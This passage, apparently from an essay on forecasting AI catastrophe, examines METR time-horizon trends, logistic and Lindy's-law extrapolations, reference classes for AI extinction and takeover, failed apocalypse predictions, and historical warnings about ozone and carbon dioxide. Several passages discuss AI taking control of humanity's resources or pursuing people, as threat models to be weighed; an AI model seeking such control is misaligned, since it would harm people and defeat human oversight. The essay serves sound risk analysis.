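Ge and colleagues' curve fitted the data more closely than METR's exponential, but this depends on how errors are measured. They minimised the squared error in minutes, and their curve typically missed by about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's. METR had minimised errors in the logarithm, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every AI model. When errors are measured in minutes, missing GPT-5's horizon by ten minutes matters far more than overestimating GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds by a factor of a hundred, so the fit depends almost entirely on the most recent AI models. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison wasn't fair and that their statistical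 models had more adjustable parameters.

METR had already measured a model above Ge and colleagues' ceiling. In December 2025 it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes, or almost five hours, but the 95% interval ran from about 2 to 21 hours, so that measurement didn't settle the question. In the same month that Ge and colleagues published, METR tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose 12-hour horizon upset Cotra's forecast. Even the low end of that model's interval was well above the ceiling.

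METR then checked how much the 12 hours depended on its choices:

- Using only the tasks that it had kept private lowered the estimate to 7 hours and 11 minutes.
- Other reasonable ways of fitting the success rates lowered it by up to 35%.
- Allowing for errors in the estimated length of each task might lower it by about 30%, and METR couldn't rule out 60%.

Any one of these changes would still leave the horizon above the ceiling that Ge and colleagues' curve implied.

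By then the test had too few long tasks. METR had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In its revised set, only 31 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. This is why it warned against relying on measurements above 16 hours. A model with a true horizon of 20 hours would solve nearly all the same tasks as one with a true horizon of 60, so neither side could use the test to show whether growth had slowed at that level.

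In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 12 times the ceiling implied by the February fit.

METR's original exponential was also wrong, but it was too low. Cotra calculated that the pace from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, about half of what the models reached. Other researchers measured how well models do without writing out their reasoning. With data up to April 2026, their median forecast was that the horizon for such tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts it at probably 15 to 40 minutes already.

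The doubling time has also become shorter. METR's revised estimates put it at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. On a single logistic curve the doubling time can only get longer, because the growth rate falls in proportion to the fraction of the ceiling already reached. The revised estimates are evidence against AI being far up one such curve. They are stronger evidence if Fithian is right that a tenfold increase is much harder above 30 minutes than below, since growth should then have seemed to slow as models passed that level. Instead, the longest horizon rose from about one hour in February 2025 to about 12 hours in February 2026.

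### Several curves on top of one another

Ge and colleagues had a better idea in the same paper, which was to treat AI ability as the product of two technologies, each with its own logistic curve. One is the basic language model, and the other is reasoning, in which companies train a model to work through a problem step by step before answering, as OpenAI began to do with o1 in September 2024. When they fitted this version, they estimated that the basic models had passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026.

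They also proved that if several technologies multiply together and their inflection points are evenly spaced, overall growth continues until the last one levels off. Growth slows along the way because each technology that stops improving no longer adds to the growth rate. It stays exponential or speeds up only if someone introduces new technologies.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, from Astral Codex Ten, attributes the rise in the airspeed record to three or four generations of engines. Each improved until it reached its limits and was replaced by a better one, until ramjets reached about 3,500 km/h and nobody cared enough to pay for a successor. Someone who correctly forecast the limits of propellers would still have been wrong about aircraft if they had assumed the same limits applied to later engines.

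The fitted version of this model did no better than the simple curve in the short run. It stayed close to METR's original exponential until July 2026 and then flattened, but Claude Opus 4.6 was ahead of that exponential by February. Still, the model gives critics and forecasters something specific to argue about. Ge and colleagues say the question becomes whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, which only people who know the field can answer. A forecaster who extends the line assumes such breakthroughs will keep coming.

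### Forecasts that kept predicting a bend

Astral Codex Ten gives third place in its "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" to the United Nations. UN forecasters repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would soon level off, but they kept falling at about the same pace. Second place goes to the International Energy Agency. Successive editions of its *World Energy Outlook* projected that annual solar additions would stay roughly level or drop, but solar power kept growing. First place goes to Ge and colleagues, which is a little harsh given their stated aim.

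The UN and the agency used more elaborate methods than fitting a sigmoid, but their mistakes look like the one that Sandberg and colleagues found in their simulations. Birth rates do have to stop falling at some point, and South Korea's may have done so in 2025. The forecasters correctly expected a bend, but for years they misjudged its timing.

The hall of fame is a biased sample, though, because it contains only failed forecasts that a trend would level off. It would exclude Hubbert's forecast for US oil and an engineer's forecast that ramjets would top out at about 3,500 km/h. The examples show that experts can make this mistake many times in a row, but not how often forecasts of levelling-off are wrong.

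### Lindy's law

In his essay, Alexander uses these failures to challenge anyone who says that AI will level off before it becomes dangerous. He says that if they have a model of AI progress, they should describe it, account for obvious factors like the growth of data centres, and explain where existing models went wrong. If they regard AI progress as a mystery, they should accept Lindy's law, which he takes to mean that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has.

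His example is a geyser. If a sign says the geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, it is very unlikely to erupt in the next hour, because that would mean you had arrived at the very end of a long wait. If the sign says it erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

For AI, Alexander counts from 2019, so the trend has lasted seven years, and he gives it a 22% chance of ending within the next two. To derive this figure, assume that we have come across the trend at a random point in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed, u, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If it has lasted a years so far, its whole life is a/u years. It will end within the next b years if

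a/u < a + b, or equivalently u > a/(a + b)

and the probability of that is

1 − a/(a + b) = b/(a + b)

With a = 7 and b = 2, this gives 2/9, or 22%. If b equals a, the probability is 50%, so the median time left equals the time so far. The average time left is infinite because a few trends would last extraordinarily long, so the law describes the median. The chance of an eruption in the next hour is about one in 900 million for the first geyser and 86% for the second.

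The result depends on when the trend began:

| Start of the trend | Years so far | Chance that it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1965, when Gordon Moore described the regular doubling of components on a chip | 61 | 3% |
| 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests | 14 | 13% |
| 2017, the earliest date that Alexander mentions | 9 | 18% |
| 2019, the date that he uses | 7 | 22% |
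| 2024, when time horizons began to double faster | 2 | 50% |

Alexander says that a trend's age should be measured from when it last changed shape. By that standard, 2024 may be the best starting point, since METR's doubling time since 2024 is less than half its doubling time since 2019. His rule would then give an even chance that the current pace ends within two years, which is much closer to what many sceptics believe.

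The law also assumes that we have arrived at a random moment, but people may start to discuss a trend only when it has become dramatic. Sandberg and colleagues think we can use a similar principle, proposed by the physicist J. Richard Gott, to estimate the date of an inflection point if we know when growth started, though they recommend caution. They warn against using it to estimate the height of the curve, because a sigmoid curve spends most of its time near the bottom or the top, and we are least likely to find it halfway up.

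Despite these problems, Alexander's dilemma works against anyone who is confident that AI will level off soon, because that forecast needs either a model or a reason why this trend should end sooner than its age suggests. The dilemma works less well against someone who says only that the trend might end at any time, because that claim is consistent with Lindy's law.

That person can even use the law to estimate roughly how much to discount the extrapolation. Suppose that AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is 50 times a working week, or between five and six more doublings. At the long-run doubling time of seven months, those doublings would take 3.3 years, and a trend that began in 2019 has a 68% chance of lasting that long. At a doubling time of four months, they would take 1.9 years, and a trend that began in 2024 has about an even chance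 of lasting that long. Someone who knows only the age of the trend should therefore reduce the forecaster's probability for this step by between a third and a half, or by less if AI could still reach that horizon after the trend slowed.

### A ceiling below the danger

If a critic persuades the listener in the running example only that growth must level off eventually, the listener stays at 29%. Levelling off is certain whether or not a catastrophe is coming, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

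Knowing that a growing trend has a ceiling is little comfort, as pandemics show. Every pandemic levels off, but in the simplest model, new infections start to fall only once a fraction 1 − 1/R of the population has been infected, where R is the number of people each infected person would infect if nobody were immune. If R is 3, that is two-thirds of the population. To reassure anyone, a critic would have to argue that the ceiling is much lower than this or that the disease is mild. Similarly, a critic of an AI forecast has to argue that AI will level off before it becomes dangerous.

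Evidence of slower growth is useful, but it does not show that there is a ceiling. Some of the best such evidence comes from Naam. He calculates that in September 2026 the METR trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate, 133 times the figure from inside OpenAI and 177 times the one from Google. That puts the companies' own horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend would predict.

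If AI becomes dangerous when it can do a year's worth of this messier work, it has much further to go. Getting from 12 minutes to 2,000 hours would take about 13 doublings. That is more than four years if each doubling takes four months, and almost eight if each takes seven. Naam's data suggest it could take even longer. This is a strong reason to doubt a forecast for 2027 but a much weaker reason to doubt one for 2060, because even slow exponential growth, if it showed no sign of stopping, would reach 2,000 hours well before then.

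To predict when growth will stop, critics need to know what is driving it. One possible driver is increased spending. Suppose companies use 5% of their computing power for a new training method, and increase this amount tenfold each year while their total computing power only triples. After about two and a half years, the method will be using all of their computing power, and from then on its use can grow only as fast as the total. Critics could use this reasoning to predict when growth will slow without fitting a curve. They would still have to show that AI will not be dangerous by then, and that threefold growth a year would not be enough to make it dangerous later.

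METR looked for limits of this kind in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on confidential information from the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from increasing further. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The failure to find a bottleneck deserves some weight, but outsiders can't check how thorough the search was, and it covered only one company.

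## With which past cases should the forecast be compared?

Someone who can't work out when a trend will stop can instead ask how similar cases turned out. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a textbook on decision-making for Israeli schools. Each member wrote down how long they thought the work would take, and their estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how other such teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had not thought of this when he made his own estimate, which was as hopeful as everyone else's. The team took another eight years to finish the book.

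Kahneman and Amos Tversky later called these two ways of forecasting the inside view and the outside view. The inside view starts from the details of the case, such as how many chapters the team has already written. The outside view sets most of those details aside and starts from a reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster compares with the new one. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class.

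Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large building projects, turned the outside view into a procedure. The planner picks a class of finished projects, finds out how far each one went over budget, and places the new project within that spread. In a 2002 study of 258 transport projects, he and two colleagues found that railways cost on average 45% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. Under British government guidance from 2004, which uses figures of this kind, a railway planner who will accept a 50% chance of going over budget should add 40% to the estimate, and one who will accept only a 20% chance should add 57%. A tram line estimated at £255 million would get a budget of £357 million or £400 million.

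Comparing a forecast with past cases works well for railways and roads because hundreds have been finished, their costs are on record, and planners keep making the same mistake. None of these conditions holds for forecasts of AI catastrophe.

### One case, many classes

Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 50-year-old man is to die within ten years. He smokes, but he also runs marathons. Smokers die at a much higher rate than marathon runners, and there may be too few marathon runners who smoke to give a reliable rate of their own. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a comparison group the reference class problem. In *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that every account of probability faces a version of it, not only the view that probabilities are frequencies, because a probability always depends on what one takes as given.

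*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can keep the problem small for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. An insurer with a million customers can therefore live with it. Someone who wants the probability of one particular catastrophe is in a worse position, as these possible classes for AI show:

| Reference class | Share that ended in extinction |
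|---|---|
| Past predictions that the world was about to end | 0% |
| Large animal species, when an average primate species appeared | 0.1% |
| Large animal species, when an average great ape species appeared | 6% |
| Large animal species, when humans arrived | 50% |
| Other human species, such as Neanderthals, after ours spread | 100% |

The three middle rows all use the fact that about half of all large animal species died out after humans reached them. There are eight living species of great ape, counting humans, and the other seven seem to have caused no such extinctions, so the average for a great ape species is an eighth of 50%. The average across the 450 or so primate species is far lower. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, but, as Carlsmith has pointed out, they have never controlled what happens to mice as a species. Whether to divide by 1, 8 or 450 therefore depends on whether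 AI would be to us as humans were to mammoths, or as chimpanzees are to mice.

### Averaging the classes

The middle rows come from Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, who tried to use as many classes as possible instead of defending one. He collected dozens of base rates, grouped them, and adapted them to the question of whether AGI with superhuman abilities would cause human extinction within 50 years:

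| Group | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable species | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that might have looked threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Serious defects in cars, drugs and other products | almost 0% | 59% | 2.3% |
| Accidents with AI so far | 0% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other threats to humanity, such as asteroids | 0% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

Some of these figures are based on very little data. When he wrote, AI systems had killed people in at most a few dozen incidents, and he extrapolated from those to one that kills eight billion. He says himself that none of the curves he tried fitted the data.

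The figures for inventions depend heavily on how one counts. No invention has caused human extinction, but Freitas-Groff did not want to conclude from a limited number of cases that none ever could. He used a standard correction for small samples. If n inventions have passed without an extinction, the estimated chance for the next one is

0.5 / (n + 1)

With no inventions to count, the formula gives 50%. Freitas-Groff sorted threatening inventions into about nine broad categories, which gives 5%. When he counted them one by one, he found about 80, which gives 0.6%. He expects these estimates to be too high because they start from 50% and leave out everything else we know, such as how long humans have already survived.

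He then averaged the groups' estimates, giving the most weight to more capable species and the next most to other threats to humanity. The ordinary average was about 4% and the geometric average about 0.03%, so the choice of average changed the result by a factor of more than 100. If the listener is unsure which class is the right guide, the ordinary average is the one to bet on, for the same reason as with the two bags of balls. Other ways of interpreting and combining the classes gave probabilities of extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

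The 2% prior in the running example falls within this range, which is some reassurance that it isn't arbitrary. But the range is far too wide to settle much. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise a prior of 1 in 10,000 to 0.2%, and a prior of 1 in 6 to 80%.

Freitas-Groff argues that some reference classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or a low figure. This is his answer to people who dismiss such exercises as "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps offering its favourite comparison. Here a high figure depends mostly on the comparison with other species. He also separates extinction from AI taking control of the resources that humans now use, two outcomes that people tend to treat as one. His classes gave 5% to 60% for AI taking control, well above the figures for extinction. A listener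 who counts a permanent loss of control as a catastrophe should therefore start with a higher estimate than one who counts only extinction.

### The claim that no class fits

Narayanan and Kapoor think that no comparison with past cases can justify a number for a long-range catastrophe forecast. In their AI as Normal Technology essay on risk probabilities, they arrange forecasts by how closely the past cases resemble the new one. Coin tosses are at the end where the resemblance is closest. For car accidents, an insurer's estimate might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which is accurate enough for the insurer's business. Political events are harder to forecast this way. No country had left the euro by 2015, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit could be treated as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change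 of currency.

Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is much harder to compare with past cases, though they accept that the difference is "a matter of degree, not kind". They say that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether people can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. They make an exception for asteroids. Nobody has watched a huge one hit the Earth, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how much rarer large ones are.

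Forecasters reply that people often have to judge events without good precedents, and sometimes do it well. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, yet governments need some idea of how likely the next conflict is to turn nuclear. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022. Al Jazeera published an article titled "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine" on 9 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

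This is good evidence that people can forecast wars, but Narayanan and Kapoor did not deny that. The invasion had plenty of rough precedents, forecasters had fresh news every week, and they soon found out who was right.

If nothing in the past resembles AI closely enough to give a base rate for catastrophe, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, then the past can't give a reassuring base rate either. Someone who accepts their argument can't go on to say that inventions have always turned out fine, so AI probably will too. They must get their prior from somewhere else or do without one.

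Precedents may also be easier to find for one step of a forecast than for the whole. There have been many steady technical trends, and a forecaster could count how many lasted another three years. The forecaster could also use records of companies that found a fault in a product and had to choose between delaying and releasing it. Each set of cases is evidence about a number the forecaster needs, though neither gives a probability of extinction.

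### Predictions that the world would end

Sceptics most often appeal to the top row of the first table, the centuries of failed predictions that the world would end. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor makes a secular version of this argument. He writes that since the First World War the public has feared that one technology after another would destroy civilisation, from bombers to the ordinary running of industry, and that AI is the latest.

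Every prediction of human extinction on record is bound to be a failure, because a correct one would leave nobody to write it down. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post from the blog Cold Button Issues, concludes that this record should hardly reassure us, and adds that, for all we know, "doomsday preachers may be great at their job."

The post relies on Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, who were mainly concerned with natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. They describe an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some histories leave anyone to study them. Imagine 1,000 planets like the Earth. A catastrophe strikes half of them, and the inhabitants survive it on one planet in ten. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, the 500 that escaped and 50 that recovered. Only 50 of the 550, or 9%, have the catastrophe in their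 past, although its real probability was 50%. In general, if the catastrophe has probability P and the inhabitants survive it with probability Q, the share of inhabited planets with one in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If Q is zero, the whole expression is zero for any value of P. Ćirković and colleagues therefore argue that we can't learn from history how likely an event is if it would be certain to kill everyone.

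The arithmetic behind the anthropic shadow argument is right, but the conclusion may not follow. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that it leaves out the evidence that survival itself provides. Survivors will tend to see fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate would suggest. But long survival is also more likely where catastrophes are rare, so their survival is evidence of a low rate. Thomas shows that in a simple model the two effects cancel out, so survivors with a long enough history can use the observed frequency to estimate the true rate.

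He explains this with the example of Jacob, who tosses a coin many times to find out whether it is biased. Jacob's dog may bark whenever the coin lands heads, but it never does. Jacob should still estimate the bias by counting heads, because once he knows how many there were, the dog's silence adds no information about the coin. A fatal eruption is like a bark, and our survival is like the silence. A commenter under *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* had made much the same argument with a coin and a painted tile. The blogger replied that people can see either colour of tile, whereas nobody can observe being dead.

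That difference is real, but it is hard to see why it should matter. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner would not have been alive to observe the other outcome, but still has excellent reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that doomsday warnings of a certain kind are right one time in ten, and a 50% chance that they are right one time in a thousand. Suppose also that a correct warning means extinction, and that humanity has survived twenty such warnings. The chance of surviving all twenty was 12% at the higher rate and 98% at the lower one. If Thomas is right that survival counts as evidence, the listener's confidence in the higher rate should fall from 50% to 11%, and the chance that the next warning is correct should fall from about 5% to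 1.2%. If survival were no evidence, the chance that the next warning is correct would stay at about 5%.

Selection can't explain away most of the failed forecasts. A famine or a war that ends civilisation would leave many people alive to remember who predicted it. In the model of Ćirković and colleagues, if humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a catastrophe whose probability is 50%, the historical record understates that probability by only about 5%.

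The record is still weaker evidence than it sounds because it is short. If each of Freitas-Groff's nine categories of threatening invention had carried a 10% chance of extinction, humanity would have had a 39% chance of surviving them all. Most of those inventions also could have killed everyone only by accident or in a war, and it is difficult to kill everyone in either way. The forecaster worries about a system that might pursue people who hide from it.

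### The people who give the warnings

The failed predictions are better evidence about how people come to believe in a catastrophe. According to Palladium, they usually follow the same pattern. Some intellectuals describe a process that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is often sound. Then they or their followers use much looser assumptions to describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat this account without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest, though hardly anyone has refuted the original argument.

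Landau-Taylor also observes that the fears that caught on were not necessarily the best founded. Engineered pandemics, for example, never frightened the public as global warming did. He thinks a fear's success depended partly on which causes the most capable activists took up, and partly on whether the danger fitted the story of a civilisation destroyed by its own pride.

If widespread alarm would often arise even without danger, it is poor evidence of danger. Suppose the public would become alarmed about AI in 90% of the worlds where AI is dangerous and 45% of those where it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so alarm alone should raise a listener's probability of danger from 2% to about 4%. A forecaster who cites polls or the number of worried people therefore adds little support for the forecast.

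The same history is a reason to examine the step from "possible" to "soon", where Landau-Taylor thinks most people who make such arguments cheat. He complains that careful writers only describe scenarios, so nobody can prove them wrong. *AI 2027* is a partial example. It had to add a note explaining that 2027 was its authors' single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates ran from 2028 to 2032. But it also made predictions about 2025, and its authors published a grading of them, which is more than most people who predict catastrophe have done. Palladium goes too far when it says that such models have "no value whatsoever for predicting the future".

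Others have noticed how closely stories about AI resemble religious ones, with a superhuman being who brings either destruction or paradise. The belief in an AI catastrophe might come from an old habit of mind. Or, as one reader suggested, the danger might be real but so unfamiliar that people describe it with the only stories they have. The resemblance is more likely if the belief comes from habit, so it counts somewhat against the forecast, but nobody has a good way to say by how much.

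Landau-Taylor says people should judge each prediction on its technical merits and insist on an argument with no missing steps. He does not claim that past failures refute the next prediction.

### What "the outside view" has come to mean

Many people who say that AI catastrophe is unlikely "on the outside view" have not counted any past cases. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021), who later helped write *AI 2027*, listed the methods he had heard people call the outside view, including extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to a crowd, correcting for a suspected bias, and feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction. One well-known forecasting model appeared both on this list and on his list of things people call the inside view. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses he came across involved a reference class.

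Kokotajlo objects that people trust these other methods because of evidence that supports a different one. Flyvbjerg's figures show that planners do better when they consult a record of finished projects, but not that anyone does better by distrusting ideas that sound strange. Kokotajlo thinks every method on his list is useful at times, including that kind of distrust, but he wants people to stop saying "outside view" and name the method they mean.

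A later reviewer of the post thought a permanent ban on the phrase "outside view" was excessive, and said that remembering to take the outside view had often led to better predictions. Another reader defended the phrase as a rough name for reasoning from patterns instead of mechanisms. Kokotajlo stood by the ban but called a milder proposal, that people should say what they mean when they use the phrase, very sensible. The milder proposal would be enough to expose the problem in most arguments about AI, because "on the outside view this is unlikely" might mean that 0 out of 20 similar predictions came true, or only that the speaker finds the idea odd.

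### A fair comparison

A critic who wants to use a reference class should define it before looking up the base rate, since anyone who has already seen the rates can pick the class they prefer. The definition has to be exact enough for somebody else to find the same cases, and it has to include what counts as a correct forecast. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. In that war, bombers destroyed whole cities and about 7% of Europe's people died, mostly from causes other than bombing. Baldwin was wrong about the end of civilisation, but his warning would count as correct if the class required only terrible harm.

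Suppose a critic finds 20 predictions since 1918 that a technology would destroy civilisation within 30 years, all of them wrong. The formula for small samples gives 0.5/21, or about 2.4%. The critic should then try a class that an opponent might choose, such as great apes, for which the average is 6%. If both classes seem equally good guides, averaging the two figures gives about 4%.

The next step is to adjust for whatever makes AI different. The critic might halve the odds, to about 2%, because people can design and test AI systems, whereas mammoths couldn't influence human evolution. A forecaster might double them, to about 8%, because an AI, unlike a bomb, could pursue goals. They still disagree, but each has stated an adjustment and a reason that the other can challenge. The forecaster should then leave the point about goals out of the later evidence, or it will raise the listener's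 credence twice.

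## Why did experts reject earlier warnings that proved right?

A count of failed predictions leaves out the cases in which experts wrongly dismissed a danger. Some of those cases are documented well enough to show what the critics objected to, whether they had an account of their own, and what changed people's minds.

### Chlorine and the ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy part of the ozone layer, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers liked these gases, called chlorofluorocarbons or CFCs, because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, nothing near the ground breaks them down, and they don't wash out in rain. Molina and Rowland calculated that they would last 40 to 150 years. In that time they drift up to between 20 and 40 km, where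 ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms. Each atom can then destroy ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again, so a little chlorine can destroy a great deal of ozone. Molina and Rowland did not calculate how much ozone would be lost, but they pointed out that, at 1972 production rates, CFCs would eventually release chlorine atoms in about the same number as the nitric oxide molecules expected from high-flying aircraft. Other researchers had estimated that the aircraft would reduce ozone by 6%.

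DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, replied that nobody had measured any loss of ozone and that every estimate of future losses came from a computer model. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making any CFC that reputable evidence showed to be a health hazard. Other defenders of the industry said, correctly, that volcanoes put far more chlorine into the air than spray cans did, but most of that chlorine dissolves in water and rains out before it reaches the ozone layer. The industry offered no rival forecast beyond the assumption that the ozone layer would stay as it was.

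Even if the theory was right, the loss of ozone would have been too small to detect when critics asked for a measurement. Molina and Rowland expected CFCs to reach 10 to 30 times their 1974 level if production stayed constant. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss of ozone at about 7%. If the loss grew in proportion to the amount of CFCs, it would have been between 0.2% and 0.7% in 1974, and even less because CFCs take time to drift up to the ozone layer. Ozone varies far more than this with the season and the latitude, as Rowland (2006) shows. The lack of a measured loss was therefore about as probable if the theory was right as if it was wrong, so a listener who gave the theory a 29% chance should not have changed that estimate.

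It made more sense to ask for evidence of the intermediate steps, and researchers soon found some. Within about two years, instruments on balloons had detected both CFCs and chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) in the stratosphere.

The size of the forecast ozone loss kept changing. In 1976 Rowland and Molina realised that a compound called chlorine nitrate temporarily locks up some of the chlorine, which lowered the estimates. As new laboratory measurements came in, the National Academy of Sciences' figure rose from 7% to more than 16% in 1979, then fell to between 2% and 4% in 1984. The 1984 models were still leaving something out, and anyone who said so at the time would have been right.

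In May 1985 three British scientists, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that October ozone levels over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted such a loss. The models covered only reactions between gases, but in the Antarctic winter, thin clouds form in the stratosphere, and chlorine compounds react on the surfaces of the cloud particles. These compounds do little harm as gases, but when the sun returns in spring, the products of the surface reactions release chlorine that destroys ozone within weeks. Molina and Rowland had remarked in 1974 that scientists knew essentially nothing about reactions of this kind.

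Rival explanations did appear at this point. Some scientists thought that air low in ozone was rising from below, and others blamed nitrogen compounds produced by a peak in solar activity. These explanations led to different predictions about what an aircraft would find inside the hole. Measurements from a flight into the hole in September 1987 showed that chlorine monoxide rose steeply just where ozone fell. That same month, governments agreed on a protocol to control CFC emissions (*This Week’s Citation Classic*, 1987) without waiting for the results. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop producing CFCs. In *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion by Chlorofluorocarbons (Nobel Lecture)*, Rowland (1996) reported that some CFCs had already peaked in the atmosphere, though he expected large ozone losses every Antarctic spring until the middle of the twenty-first century.

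Molina and Rowland were right that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone, but forecasters were wrong about where, how fast and how much. Their critics had good reason to distrust the models, but the factors the models left out made the danger worse.

### Carbon dioxide and the climate

Guy Stewart Callendar was a British steam engineer who studied the weather in his spare time. In *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature*, Callendar (1938) estimated that burning fuel had added about 150 billion tons of carbon dioxide to the air in half a century. He thought three-quarters of it was still there and was warming the world by 0.003°C a year. Hawkins and Jones (2013), in *On increasing global temperatures*, note that his records from 147 weather stations showed warming at about twice that rate, so carbon dioxide could account for roughly half of the warming.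 They also found that his temperature series closely matches a modern one.

Callendar thought a little warming would help farmers in the north and keep the glaciers away, so he wasn't warning of a catastrophe. But later warnings depend on his claim that burning fuel raises temperatures, and most meteorologists rejected it.

Experts rejected early warnings about carbon dioxide because they believed the gas made no difference to the climate. In 1929 George Simpson, the head of Britain's Meteorological Office, wrote that it was generally accepted that changes in the gas "can have no appreciable effect on the climate". Fleming's *The Carbon Dioxide Theory of Climate Change* lists Simpson's three reasons. He argued that carbon dioxide absorbs heat only in a narrow band of wavelengths, that the amount already in the air absorbs all it can in that band, so adding more would have no effect, and that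 water vapour absorbs the same wavelengths.

When Callendar presented his paper, Simpson called the match between carbon dioxide and temperature "rather a coincidence" and implied that a non-expert could not understand the atmosphere well enough to do the calculation, according to Nautilus' *The Part-Time Climate Scientist*. In the discussion printed with the paper, meteorologists questioned the radiation physics and the accuracy of the carbon dioxide measurements. A rival explanation was that the warming was a natural fluctuation or came from a change in air circulation. Callendar had also expected a vaguer doubt, and began the paper by saying that few experts would admit that human activities could influence "phenomena of so vast a scale".

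Some of the criticism was correct. Callendar had ignored convection, in which rising warm air carries heat upward. He had also ignored the extra water vapour that warmer air can hold, which would add to the warming, and the extra clouds it might form, which could reduce it. The American Institute of Physics' *Basic Radiation Calculations* (2024) concludes that his calculations "failed to convince anyone". These faults could have made his figure for the warming either too high or too low, so they were good reasons to distrust it, but not to think the true figure was close to zero.

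Only Simpson's argument could show that, and it was wrong. It relied on old measurements at sea-level pressure, where colliding molecules smear the absorption into wide bands. In the thin, cold air higher up, each band splits into narrow lines with gaps between them, and there is hardly any water vapour to fill the gaps. It also doesn't matter much whether the lower air already absorbs all it can, because heat escapes to space from a layer high in the atmosphere. Adding carbon dioxide moves that layer higher, where the air is colder and gives off less heat. The Earth then loses less energy than it receives until everything below has warmed enough to restore the balance.

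Scientists could have worked out the main points in the 1930s. In 1931 Edward Hulburt, a physicist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, used better absorption data, allowed for convection, and found that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by several degrees. Nobody noticed, because meteorologists didn't normally read work by people who studied radio waves. Callendar pointed out in 1941 that absorption was more complicated than scientists had assumed. Opinion began to change only after Lewis Kaplan in 1952 and Gilbert Plass in 1956 did the calculation layer by layer through the atmosphere, using new measurements that the American military had largely paid for. Around 1960 Charles Keeling showed that carbon dioxide in the air really was rising fast.

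Suppose a meteorologist in 1938 was 90% sure that Simpson was right about absorption, and thought Callendar had an even chance of being right if Simpson was wrong. That meteorologist should have given Callendar's claim a 5% chance of being true. That figure is low, and fairly reasonable on the evidence most meteorologists had, but it is high enough to justify paying for new absorption measurements.

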